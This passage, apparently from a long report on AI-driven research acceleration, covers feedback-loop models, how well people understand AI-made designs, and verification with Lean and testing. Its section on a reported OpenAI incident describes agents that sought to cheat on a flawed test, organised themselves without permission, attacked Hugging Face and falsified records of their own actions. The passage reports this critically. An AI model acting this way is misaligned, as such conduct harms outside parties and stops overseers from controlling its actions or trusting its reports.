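where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is smaller, progress slows down. Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

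Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. With their average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training roughly every 4.5 months. If the first doubling of A takes that long, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

That result is sensitive to its assumptions. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range for r includes values below 1, at which the acceleration would not happen. The speed also depends on λ. If λ were 0.5 and β fell in proportion, leaving r unchanged, the same method would give about 44 months instead of 17. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of agents first join the work.

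It also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, which Chan, Winter and colleagues discuss separately. They accept that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about large models, though researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones. Data may be less of an obstacle in AI research than in biology, since an agent can change a program and measure the effect straight away. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but argue that the stakes justify preparing for an explosion.

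#### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already keep itself going. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. To measure capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results in one score, and they multiply three quantities:

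1. The return to research. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so they set this at 1.
2. The gain in research productivity from each additional point on the index. Their rough estimate, based on how much AI companies say AI speeds up their engineers, is 9%, or 0.09.
3. The effect of better algorithms on capability. When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, the index rises by about 6.5 points.

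The product, 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, is about 0.6. An improvement in algorithms makes AI more capable, which leads to a further improvement about 0.6 times as large, so the gains shrink with every round unless the company also adds people or chips. A self-sustaining loop needs a product above 1, which would take a gain of at least 15% per point instead of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but that the loop seems to be getting stronger.

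Different inputs could reverse this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that the efficiency of the whole AI-building process improves tenfold each year, rather than threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and there are signs of such growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies don't publish how they divide their research spending, so outsiders can't determine whether the loop is already self-sustaining.

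Even if the loop sustains itself, AI might improve quickly at problems where a program can check the answer, including many of the problems in making AI more efficient, but not much at anything else. The contrast between scored and unscored research in the tests of 2026 makes this plausible. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth to come in spurts, as agents improve one part of the process until another part limits progress. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency.

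#### How quickly the loop can turn

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time the loop takes to get from one improved system to the next. Many models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, and some of their curves reach infinity by a fixed date. Ord proves that if improvement comes in steps, this can happen only when the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period.

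The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of how AI research could speed itself up. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. But suppose no generation can take less than three months, which is about how long a large training run can last today. Then at most four generations fit into a year, and capability stays finite however big each improvement is.

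Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability, so the result matters mainly for the shape of the curve. Progress could still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a fast but steady rate once the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally level off. He also shows that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will run away without strong assumptions about its later course. This applies to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate and would apply equally to a future estimate of 16%.

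#### Why the experts still disagree

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop for researchers, forecasters, policy experts and AI company staff. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views were split between those who expected rapid progress to very advanced systems and those who expected slower progress that levels off much earlier.

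Toner and colleagues describe several ways the automation of AI research could unfold. Each improvement might make the next one easier until AI far exceeds human ability, or the improvements might become too small to keep the process going. A few tasks that AI can't do might limit the pace of the whole process, as in Amdahl's law. Or people might keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do, so that research speeds up but still depends on them.

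Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the argument, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. When AI takes over more tasks, one side sees the start of an acceleration, while the other says these were the easy tasks. Anthropic's report that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August 2026 does little to distinguish the four accounts, since all of them predict rising automation at first. More informative evidence would show whether overall progress speeds up along with automation, and whether researchers keep moving on to work that agents can't yet do.

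The camps also disagree about how far skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. Some participants thought it obvious that an AI system able to automate AI research could do most other things too. Others thought it would first need large amounts of data from each new field, or slow trial and error. If the second group is right, new chemistry or new machines outside AI companies would lag behind an acceleration inside them. Still, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for now.

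### When agents work together

The formula N^λ models agents as interchangeable workers who sometimes get in one another's way, and doesn't describe agents that organise themselves. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents did so without permission and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

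On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone. Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat, these agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

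One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents broke down and passed on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that began with this coordinator. The group developed its own signals for stopping or vetoing an action. Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

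The coordinator also ran into the stepping-on-toes effect, noting "too many duplicate efforts" in its reasoning. Assigning different work to different agents can reduce this duplication, so cooperation may raise λ, and an estimate based on isolated agents could be too low for agents that can communicate. Agents can also cooperate for purposes that nobody intended. Tomašev and colleagues call it collusion when some agents in a system secretly cooperate at the expense of the others or of the rules, which fits what happened here.

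According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. So about 700 agents attacked another company largely because of a mistaken belief that had spread through the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

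The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. The agents wrote mostly in English, although Schmidt had worried that agents might invent a language people can't read. The investigators still misunderstood some of what they wrote at first, and mistook one agent's name for a stage of a project.

METR's account has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long records and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, although they describe those agents as often unreliable. Some of the agents' communication was missing from the data. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, but the incident does not show how often agents will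 organise in this way. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board, and those that did had a shared reason to cheat because of the impossible tasks.

### What remains if the feedback loop stays weak

If the loop stays too weak to sustain itself, there is much less reason to fear a sudden leap from today's agents to far more capable ones. Companies would have to keep adding chips, data and people to maintain the pace of progress. These take time to acquire, and a regulator can count them more easily than it can measure an improvement in software.

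Diminishing returns reduce how much the agents discover without reducing how much they write. If λ is 0.5, 20 million agents make as much progress as about 4,500 fully effective ones, but they produce 20 million agents' worth of code and reports, much of it duplicated. Reviewers therefore have more to read for each useful result.

Large numbers also make rare results more likely. Suppose each separate attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular dangerous design. The chance that at least one of N attempts produces it is

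1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular design, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1% with 1,000 attempts and about 63% with a million. This increase doesn't require any agent to improve, but the attempts have to be different. A million copies that all try the same thousand ideas are no more likely to find the design than a thousand agents that each try a different one of those ideas.

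Coordination doesn't depend on the loop either. About 700 agents were enough to attack Hugging Face, and they ran on models that OpenAI already had in July 2026. To estimate how much risk its agents add, a company should therefore count how many can reach one another, as well as how many are running.

Finally, research can be fast when the feedback loop is weak. Ord points out that research at ten times the human pace would bring a decade of progress every year, and many of the dangers of an explosion, even if it never accelerated further.

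## Finding out what is not understood about an AI-made design

Each new design from a research agent leaves somebody to decide whether people may use it. It doesn't help that person much to hear that "nobody understands" the design, because people can be ignorant of quite different things. Four questions separate them:

1. How did the agents find the design?
2. How does it work?
3. When does it fail?
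4. Has anyone had time to look?

An organisation can say how the agents found a design only if it has a record of what they tried, what they rejected and which score they were trying to raise. Saying how the design works requires explaining what each part does and why the parts together have their effect. Saying when it fails requires knowing the conditions in which it stops working or does harm. Tests can reveal some of these conditions even if nobody can explain the design. The question about time is whether any competent person has had time to study the design. If none has, nobody yet knows whether it is hard to understand.

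The answers can differ for a single design. In the search for an enzyme that breaks down plastic, the robots' records may list every variant. A biochemist may be able to explain how the best one cuts the plastic, even though nobody knows what it would do in a river. The second-best variant may be just as easy to explain, but nobody has opened its file because there are ten thousand others.

Real cases vary just as much. The table compares metformin, a diabetes drug that people developed, with four designs that came from computer search or training.

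| Design | How did people or machines find it? | How does it work? | When does it fail? | Has anyone looked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved circuit | Known | Mostly known, except for its timing | Partly known | Yes, in detail |
| Princeton radio chips | Known | Known physics, but no account of the layout | Measurable on a prototype | Yes |
| Quantum optics experiment | Known | Explained afterwards | Calculable | Yes |
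| Chess engines | Known | Many moves unexplained | Rarely against people, but weak spots may remain | Yes, constantly |
| Metformin | Known | Partly known | Well known | Yes, for decades |

None of these designs came from a research agent. People were keen to study all of them, which may not be true of a design made by an agent.

### A circuit that evolved on a chip

The oldest machine-made design in the table is an electronic circuit from the University of Sussex. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how an evolutionary algorithm produced the circuit without a person drawing any of it. Such an algorithm randomly changes many candidates and breeds the next generation from those that score well.

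The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had to fit into a block of 10 by 10 logic cells on a reprogrammable chip, and 1,800 bits described the cells' settings and connections. The algorithm started with 50 random strings of that length. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.

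The circuit had no clock and no outside components to help it measure time. Each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people told Thompson the task couldn't be done. From about generation 4,100, the best circuit showed no fault on an oscilloscope. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson held cells at a constant value and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the 100 cells affected performance, and some of those 32 had no wired path to the output. He suggested that they might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't know.

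Thompson learned more about when the circuit failed. During the run the chip had stayed within 5 degrees of about 31 °C. When he heated it to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer steady for one of the tones. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the population needed another 100 generations to recover perfect performance. Both weaknesses arose because the algorithm had tested every candidate on one patch of one chip, at roughly one temperature, so the score didn't favour circuits that would also work in other places or at other temperatures. People who know how a search ran can often guess where its product will fail, even if they can't explain the product.

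Later tests explained much of the rest. The cells with no wired path lay beside connections whose delays had to be just right, and they altered those delays slightly. The tests did not explain where the circuit's timing came from. While the input is high, nothing in the circuit changes, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends it responds correctly to the pulse's length. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this behaviour. However, the tests did show that the circuit returns to the same fixed state in every cycle. It is therefore very unlikely to start malfunctioning after working normally for a long time, which would matter more to an engineer who wanted to use it than the missing explanation.

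Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had similar trouble with evolved oscillators, circuits meant to generate a steady wave. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), they wrote in 2002 that it had been difficult to clarify how these circuits worked. One of their circuits got its wave by picking up radio signals from a nearby computer. Switching off the computer would have made the circuit fail, and the circuit diagram alone would not have shown why.

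### Radio chips and physics experiments

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses AI to design radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in devices such as phones and car radars. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains that engineers usually start with a known arrangement of standard elements and adjust it until it passes signals as required. The group instead uses inverse design, which starts with the required behaviour. Deep learning predicts how a metal pattern will behave, so a computer can search a vast range of patterns, including ones no engineer would think to draw.

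One compact amplifier from the group keeps its gain within 3 decibels of the peak from 23.6 to 37.3 gigahertz. In an article for IEEE Spectrum, Sengupta makes the broader claim that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. He also compares one amplifier's layout to a QR code. In Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, he said of such structures: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

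That remark needs some qualification, because the chips obey well-known physics, and an engineer can calculate how signals travel through a pattern and then measure the finished chip. But the engineer can't explain which part does what, and there may be no such explanation, since the pattern may have no parts with separate functions. This matters most when the design has to change. An engineer who understands a conventional amplifier can work out which element to alter for a new frequency, but with a pattern like a QR code, they probably have to run the search again.

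In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna introduced Melvin, a program that designs quantum optics experiments. They wanted to put several photons into a complicated entangled state, in which the results of measuring one photon depend on the others in ways that classical physics can't explain. They had failed to find an arrangement of crystals, mirrors and beam splitters that would do it. Melvin combined these components at random, calculated the state each arrangement would produce, and kept useful combinations as building blocks for later attempts. It found a solution, and members of the group later built an experiment from one of its designs and produced the state they wanted.

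Krenn did not at first understand why one of Melvin's solutions worked. When he studied it, he found that it overlapped the paths of photons from different crystals, so nobody could tell which crystal a photon had come from. Physicists had used a related trick in the early 1990s but had largely neglected it since. The group turned the idea into a general method for creating entanglement, which people can now use without the program.

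Krenn could find the explanation because the experiment had a modest number of components, each with a known function, and because he took the time to study it. The chip layouts don't have such components. Thompson's circuit had them, but part of its behaviour came from physical effects that the diagram didn't show.

### Why people trust chess engines

Chess engines are a clear case of trust without explanation. In 1997 Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game in under four hours. In its first published match, against the engine Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Players now consult engines constantly. *The Legibility Problem*, a 2026 essay by Carter published by Asimov Press, points out that people trust the engines because they play better, even when their moves make no sense to anyone.

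Study has changed some of this. Carter notes that today's best grandmasters are stronger than any previous generation, partly because they study engine analysis. Researchers at Google DeepMind also extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human games and taught some of them to grandmasters, who then solved more positions the way AlphaZero would. So people can learn at least some of an engine's ideas once somebody translates them.

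It is reasonable to trust a chess engine, for reasons that have little to do with its intelligence. The rules of chess never change, every game ends with a clear result, people have watched engines play an enormous number of games, and a player who follows a bad recommendation only loses a game. But people can't tell from a superb record when a system will fail. In 2022, researchers discovered that a Go program far stronger than any person had a blind spot that a good amateur could exploit to beat it. The weakness hadn't shown up in millions of ordinary games because ordinary opponents didn't play that way.

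### Steps nobody read and steps nobody could follow

Philosophers call the missing knowledge in these cases epistemic opacity. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a particular time if the person does not then know all the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. He called it essentially opaque if human limits mean the person could never know all those steps.

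By this definition, opacity depends on who is looking and when. A proof can be opaque to an engineer but clear to a mathematician, and Melvin's solution stopped being opaque to Krenn once he had worked it out. Jedlička counts epistemic opacity among the present shortcomings of AI systems in science, but the term alone could mean either that people haven't read the steps or that they couldn't follow them if they did. Malone (2026) makes the same distinction in *AI's black box problem*, asking what happens if AI produces answers that people can't, or don't, understand.

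Much of the opacity in agents' work currently comes from steps that nobody has read. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) reports that complex systems record sequences of reasoning and tool use that are too long for people to review. Each step may be a web search or a few lines of code that any researcher could follow. To find out whether the steps are too hard to understand or just unread, an organisation can give a random sample of them to an expert with enough time. The steps are mostly just unread if the expert can follow nearly all of them, and too hard if the expert gets stuck however long they spend.

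The length of a record can blur this distinction. Suppose a record has a million steps and each takes a minute to check. One person would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A hundred people could check every step in about a month, but each would have read only a hundredth of the record. Even if they found each step sound, none of them would understand the whole, and there may be an error in how the steps fit together.

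It is much harder to show that no person could ever understand a design. Researchers studied Thompson's circuit carefully and still could not explain part of it, even though its description is only 1,800 bits long. But a better instrument might have found the cause of its timing, so their failure doesn't prove that people can't understand the circuit. Claims that nobody could ever understand a design usually rest on the fact that nobody has yet, which is weak evidence if few people have tried. By Wiener's argument, though, understanding a design only after its release is too late.

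### Findings in concepts people lack

Carter's essay describes a deeper difficulty, the "legibility problem", which it defines as the risk that scientific knowledge from AI becomes incompatible with human understanding, either because it uses concepts that don't correspond to human ones or because AI systems express it in forms suited to other AI systems. Carter separates this from the problem of understanding how a neural network works internally, since researchers might understand every part of the model that made a discovery and still not understand the discovery.

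People can use a finding without having the concept that explains it, but they will be poor at predicting when the finding will fail. A doctor in the early nineteenth century who was correctly told to wash their hands in a chlorine solution before delivering a baby could have followed the instruction and seen that fewer mothers died. Without the concept of a germ, however, the doctor would have had no way to work out that unwashed instruments were just as dangerous.

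Carter gives several reasons to expect the problem. AI scientists don't inherently need to keep to human categories, just as a chess engine doesn't need to explain its moves. Scientific revolutions such as germ theory and quantum mechanics replaced basic concepts over generations, but AI could do so in years or months. Agents may also develop their own conventions when they mostly communicate with other agents. In January 2026, people registered more than 2.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems, and some of these agents stopped using English. Carter concedes that Moltbook is closer to "AI slop" than to science.

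There is little evidence that agents already form new concepts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes automating the research process from discovering new concepts, and observes that most current systems still depend on goals, data and tools that people supply. The 936 agents in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment mostly produced variations on familiar tests. Melvin's solution looked strange but rested on an idea that physicists already had. Carter's argument is therefore a forecast about more capable systems. It gains some support from AlphaZero, which found ideas that people hadn't used, although chess, unlike science, has fixed rules.

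Carter worries mainly that valuable discoveries will go to waste. He argues that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", since any therapy or material has to pass through human laboratories, clinics and regulators. But people can use a design without knowing why it works if they have instructions for making or running it, so a lack of understanding won't reliably keep dangerous designs out of use. People already deploy chess engines without being able to interpret many of their moves, and the Princeton group has built working chips with layouts that no one can read. Regulators can block a drug they don't understand, but people can run a program without a regulator's permission.

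Carter doesn't want research to slow down, and proposes databases for AI-made findings and separate AI systems that explain results instead of discovering them. AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters suggest that such explanations can work. But a reader who lacks the concepts may not be able to tell a faithful explanation from a merely convincing one. People would have the same problem with advice from Good's ultraintelligent machine.

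### Whether anyone has interpreted the result

An explanation is of little use if nobody thinks about it. Natalie Hogg, a Cambridge astronomer who had used agents almost daily for eight months, argues in *Agentic research is oxymoronic* (2026) that human interpretation disappears from research when agents write up the results as well as compute them. She found agents useful for chores such as debugging and objects only to letting them interpret the results.

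Her argument starts from the claim that data mean nothing on their own. If an astronomer published only a measurement of how fast the universe is expanding, with its error bars, other astronomers would not accept it as a contribution. Somebody has to relate the number to other measurements and defend that interpretation against criticism. Hogg accepts that people can delegate a computation, because they can verify the answer. But an interpretation has no correct answer to compare it with, and anyone who questions it is already interpreting. The person running the agents should therefore interpret the results themselves if they can, and if they can't, they can't honestly take responsibility for the paper.

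The first half of the dilemma is too strong. By Hogg's own account, someone who seriously questions an agent's interpretation is doing interpretive work, so a person can supply the human understanding by criticising a draft as well as by writing one. She also relies on an official definition of research that requires human input. That definition may settle whether agents' output counts as research, but it doesn't change whether a molecule designed without human input cures or poisons people.

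The second half is much harder to avoid. A person who can't interpret a result can't say how it works or when it fails, and their signature on the paper would mislead readers into thinking that somebody had examined the result. This matters in practice because the agents that Kirgis, Ahmad and their colleagues tested often misinterpreted results they had computed correctly.

Hogg predicts that papers written without human understanding will make the astronomy literature "hollow", until researchers can no longer trust it or one another, but has no measurements to support this. The proposed remedies are modest. Authors would declare that they did the interpretation themselves and would publish all their data, and young researchers would get longer contracts. But authors can easily sign a false declaration, so it shows that someone did the interpretation only if it can be checked.

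Peiris (2026) is less troubled, and argues in *Large language models are not the problem* that if a language model can replicate a scientist's contribution, the problem lies with the contribution, and the field should perhaps be doing something better. This is a fair reply to researchers who fear for their jobs, but it doesn't answer Hogg, because a routine result that no one has interpreted can still mislead whoever builds on it. *Research with AI Agents* takes the middle position that researchers may delegate much of the work but remain responsible for the results and have to decide how to review them.

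### Did anyone understand metformin?

An obvious objection to these concerns is that people have always used things they didn't understand. Millions of people have taken metformin over the past seventy years or so, and, as Carter notes, scientists still can't fully explain how it works. If people accept that, it seems unfair to demand a complete explanation of an AI-made design.

The objection is sound against a ban on every design that lacks a full explanation. But metformin leaves only one of the four questions partly unanswered. Chemists know where it came from, since it was developed from herbal medicine through purified compounds, animal studies and clinical trials. Doctors know when it is dangerous, for instance in patients whose kidneys are failing, and a great many people have had time to study it.

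It is also a favorable example, because people remember the drugs that turned out well. Doctors prescribed phenformin, a close chemical relative, for the same disease. It could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The US government took it off the general market in 1977, but only after patients had died.

Three conditions made it tolerable to use metformin without fully understanding how it worked. First, adoption was slow. French doctors began prescribing it in the 1950s and American doctors in the 1990s, so any harm seen in one country could serve as a warning to others. Second, long trials measured the drug's effects on people, which didn't require knowing how it worked. Third, a tablet affects only the person who takes it, and that person can stop.

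A drug from a research agent could meet the same conditions, provided that regulators keep requiring trials. Tomašev and colleagues explain that agents can't replace trials by analysing old health records, because such records show which things occurred together under past conditions, not what caused what, and so are a poor guide to a new treatment. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents which analyse data without doing new experiments can produce many plausible but false results. It argues that in much of empirical science, only a well-designed experiment can settle whether a result is true.

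The comparison is much weaker for software, which can reach all its users almost at once. Suppose a design seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 3,000 people has about a 3% chance of including even one such case. If the design then spreads to ten million people over thirty years, doctors or engineers will probably notice the pattern after the first few of the hundred expected cases. If it reaches all ten million on the first day, most of the harm may happen before anyone notices a pattern. Software can also harm people who did not choose to run it, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

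A company can recreate some of metformin's conditions by releasing a design to a few users first, waiting, watching for failures and keeping the ability to withdraw it. Waiting gives up some of the speed that made research agents attractive, so a company with competitors will be tempted to skip it. The company can withdraw a design only while it controls every copy, which it no longer does once the files are public.

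## Checking a result that nobody fully understands

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm on paper that 83 and 97 do, without knowing how somebody found them. If every AI-made design were this easy to check, people could safely accept or reject designs they didn't understand.

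The multiplication is easy and fully checks the answer. A laboratory test of a new antibiotic may be easy too, but it shows only that the drug kills bacteria, not whether it damages the liver after ten years. Claims that a design is safe are especially hard to check because they cover every condition the design might meet. A single collapse would disprove such a claim about a bridge, but even a thousand safe crossings would leave some conditions untested.

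Checking a result is therefore easier than finding it when people can write down everything that matters about it and can, in practice, test all of it. They can do both for many proofs and some programs, but for only part of what they need to know about a molecule and for hardly any claim that a new AI system is safe.

The table compares five ways to check a design, starting with the one in which a pass shows the most.

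| Method | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement holds in every case it covers | A statement that differs from what people wanted, or a model that differs from the real object |
| Testing against a specification | The design met the specification in the cases tried | Untested cases, and requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Physical experiment | The real object behaved as measured under those conditions | Effects that are slow, rare or appear only at scale |
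| Expert judgement | Competent people looked and found no fault | Errors that experts share or can't follow |
| Checking by other AI systems | The checkers found no fault | Errors that the checkers share with the system that made the design |

Formal proof is the strongest method of checking a result, but it is often unavailable. Nobody can formally prove that a drug is safe, for example, because no complete mathematical description of the human body exists.

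### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

To prove a theorem in Lean, someone writes a formal statement of it and a proof. A small program at Lean's core then checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. The check works for a proof of ten lines or a million, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add an axiom, but a reader can search for both.

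If the check succeeds without either, the formal statement follows from Lean's standard axioms, unless the core program has a fault. Engineers can use the same technique to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which testing could not show.

The guarantee covers only the statement that was proved. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A proof about a physical machine covers only a mathematical model of the machine. A proof about the diagram of Thompson's evolved circuit would have missed the cells that affected the output without any wired path to it.

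### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results, which may each include a main theorem, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more as it obtained them. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

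In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. People have to check the rest by reading them, as they always have with mathematical papers.

The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof and in others only to clarify a hypothesis or correct a citation. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

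The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised make up 2.4% of the release. That figure is a poor estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read the remaining manuscripts carefully in a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects there are more errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

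The withdrawals also show how an error spreads when results build on one another. A paper without a formal proof inherits any mistake in the papers it relies on. A complete Lean proof prevents this, because Lean checks everything the proof uses.

OpenAI had taken responsibility for the correctness of a smaller collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and said its staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. By contrast, it described the 722 manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Anyone who wants to use a result from the 722 manuscripts should therefore check whether that particular result has a Lean proof, rather than rely on the collection's reputation.

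### Why people still have to read the statement

A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but the accompanying written proof may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who knew only that the check had succeeded might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

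Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In one step, the paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

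None of this shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim it is. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The main theorem is therefore well supported. But a mathematician who borrows an intermediate result from the paper can't assume that Lean has verified it as the paper states it.

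Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully into formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result covers all possible texts, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, so it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing a particular theorem with its formal version.

The Navier–Stokes proof is also an example of a result that people can check without learning much from it. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was correct, but James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

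#### Five physicists and a million lines of code

OpenAI's next major claim shows how much work checking a statement can take. In October 2026 the company announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians had never shown that its equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions. The proof consisted of a 1,147-page text and about a million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists, who said they "do not claim to fully understand" the text.

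Lean had checked the steps of the proof, so the committee didn't need to understand all of it. The physicists concentrated on whether the formal definitions and the theorem meant what physicists and mathematicians normally mean by them. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, explains that the theorem OpenAI offered was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. On 10 November, about two weeks after the announcement, they said they were satisfied.

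In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that OpenAI's proof is of a kind the prize rules exclude. He points out that the official description of the Yang–Mills prize problem requires a proof to establish certain properties of a limiting theory, as well as its existence. He says that OpenAI's proof shows only existence. Lean can't resolve this objection, because it doesn't depend on any faulty step. The issue is hard even for specialists, since Arthur Jaffe, who sat on the committee, also co-wrote the official description. There is a similar dispute about the earlier proof, which Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

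### Testing, and designs that fit their tests

Most programs and nearly all machines have no formal proof, so engineers test them. If a design passes n tests chosen at random from the conditions in which people will use it, statisticians can put a rough limit on how often it fails:

failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n

If a design passes 1,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.3%, because a design that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. If ten million people used the design once a day, that rate would still allow up to 30,000 failures a day.

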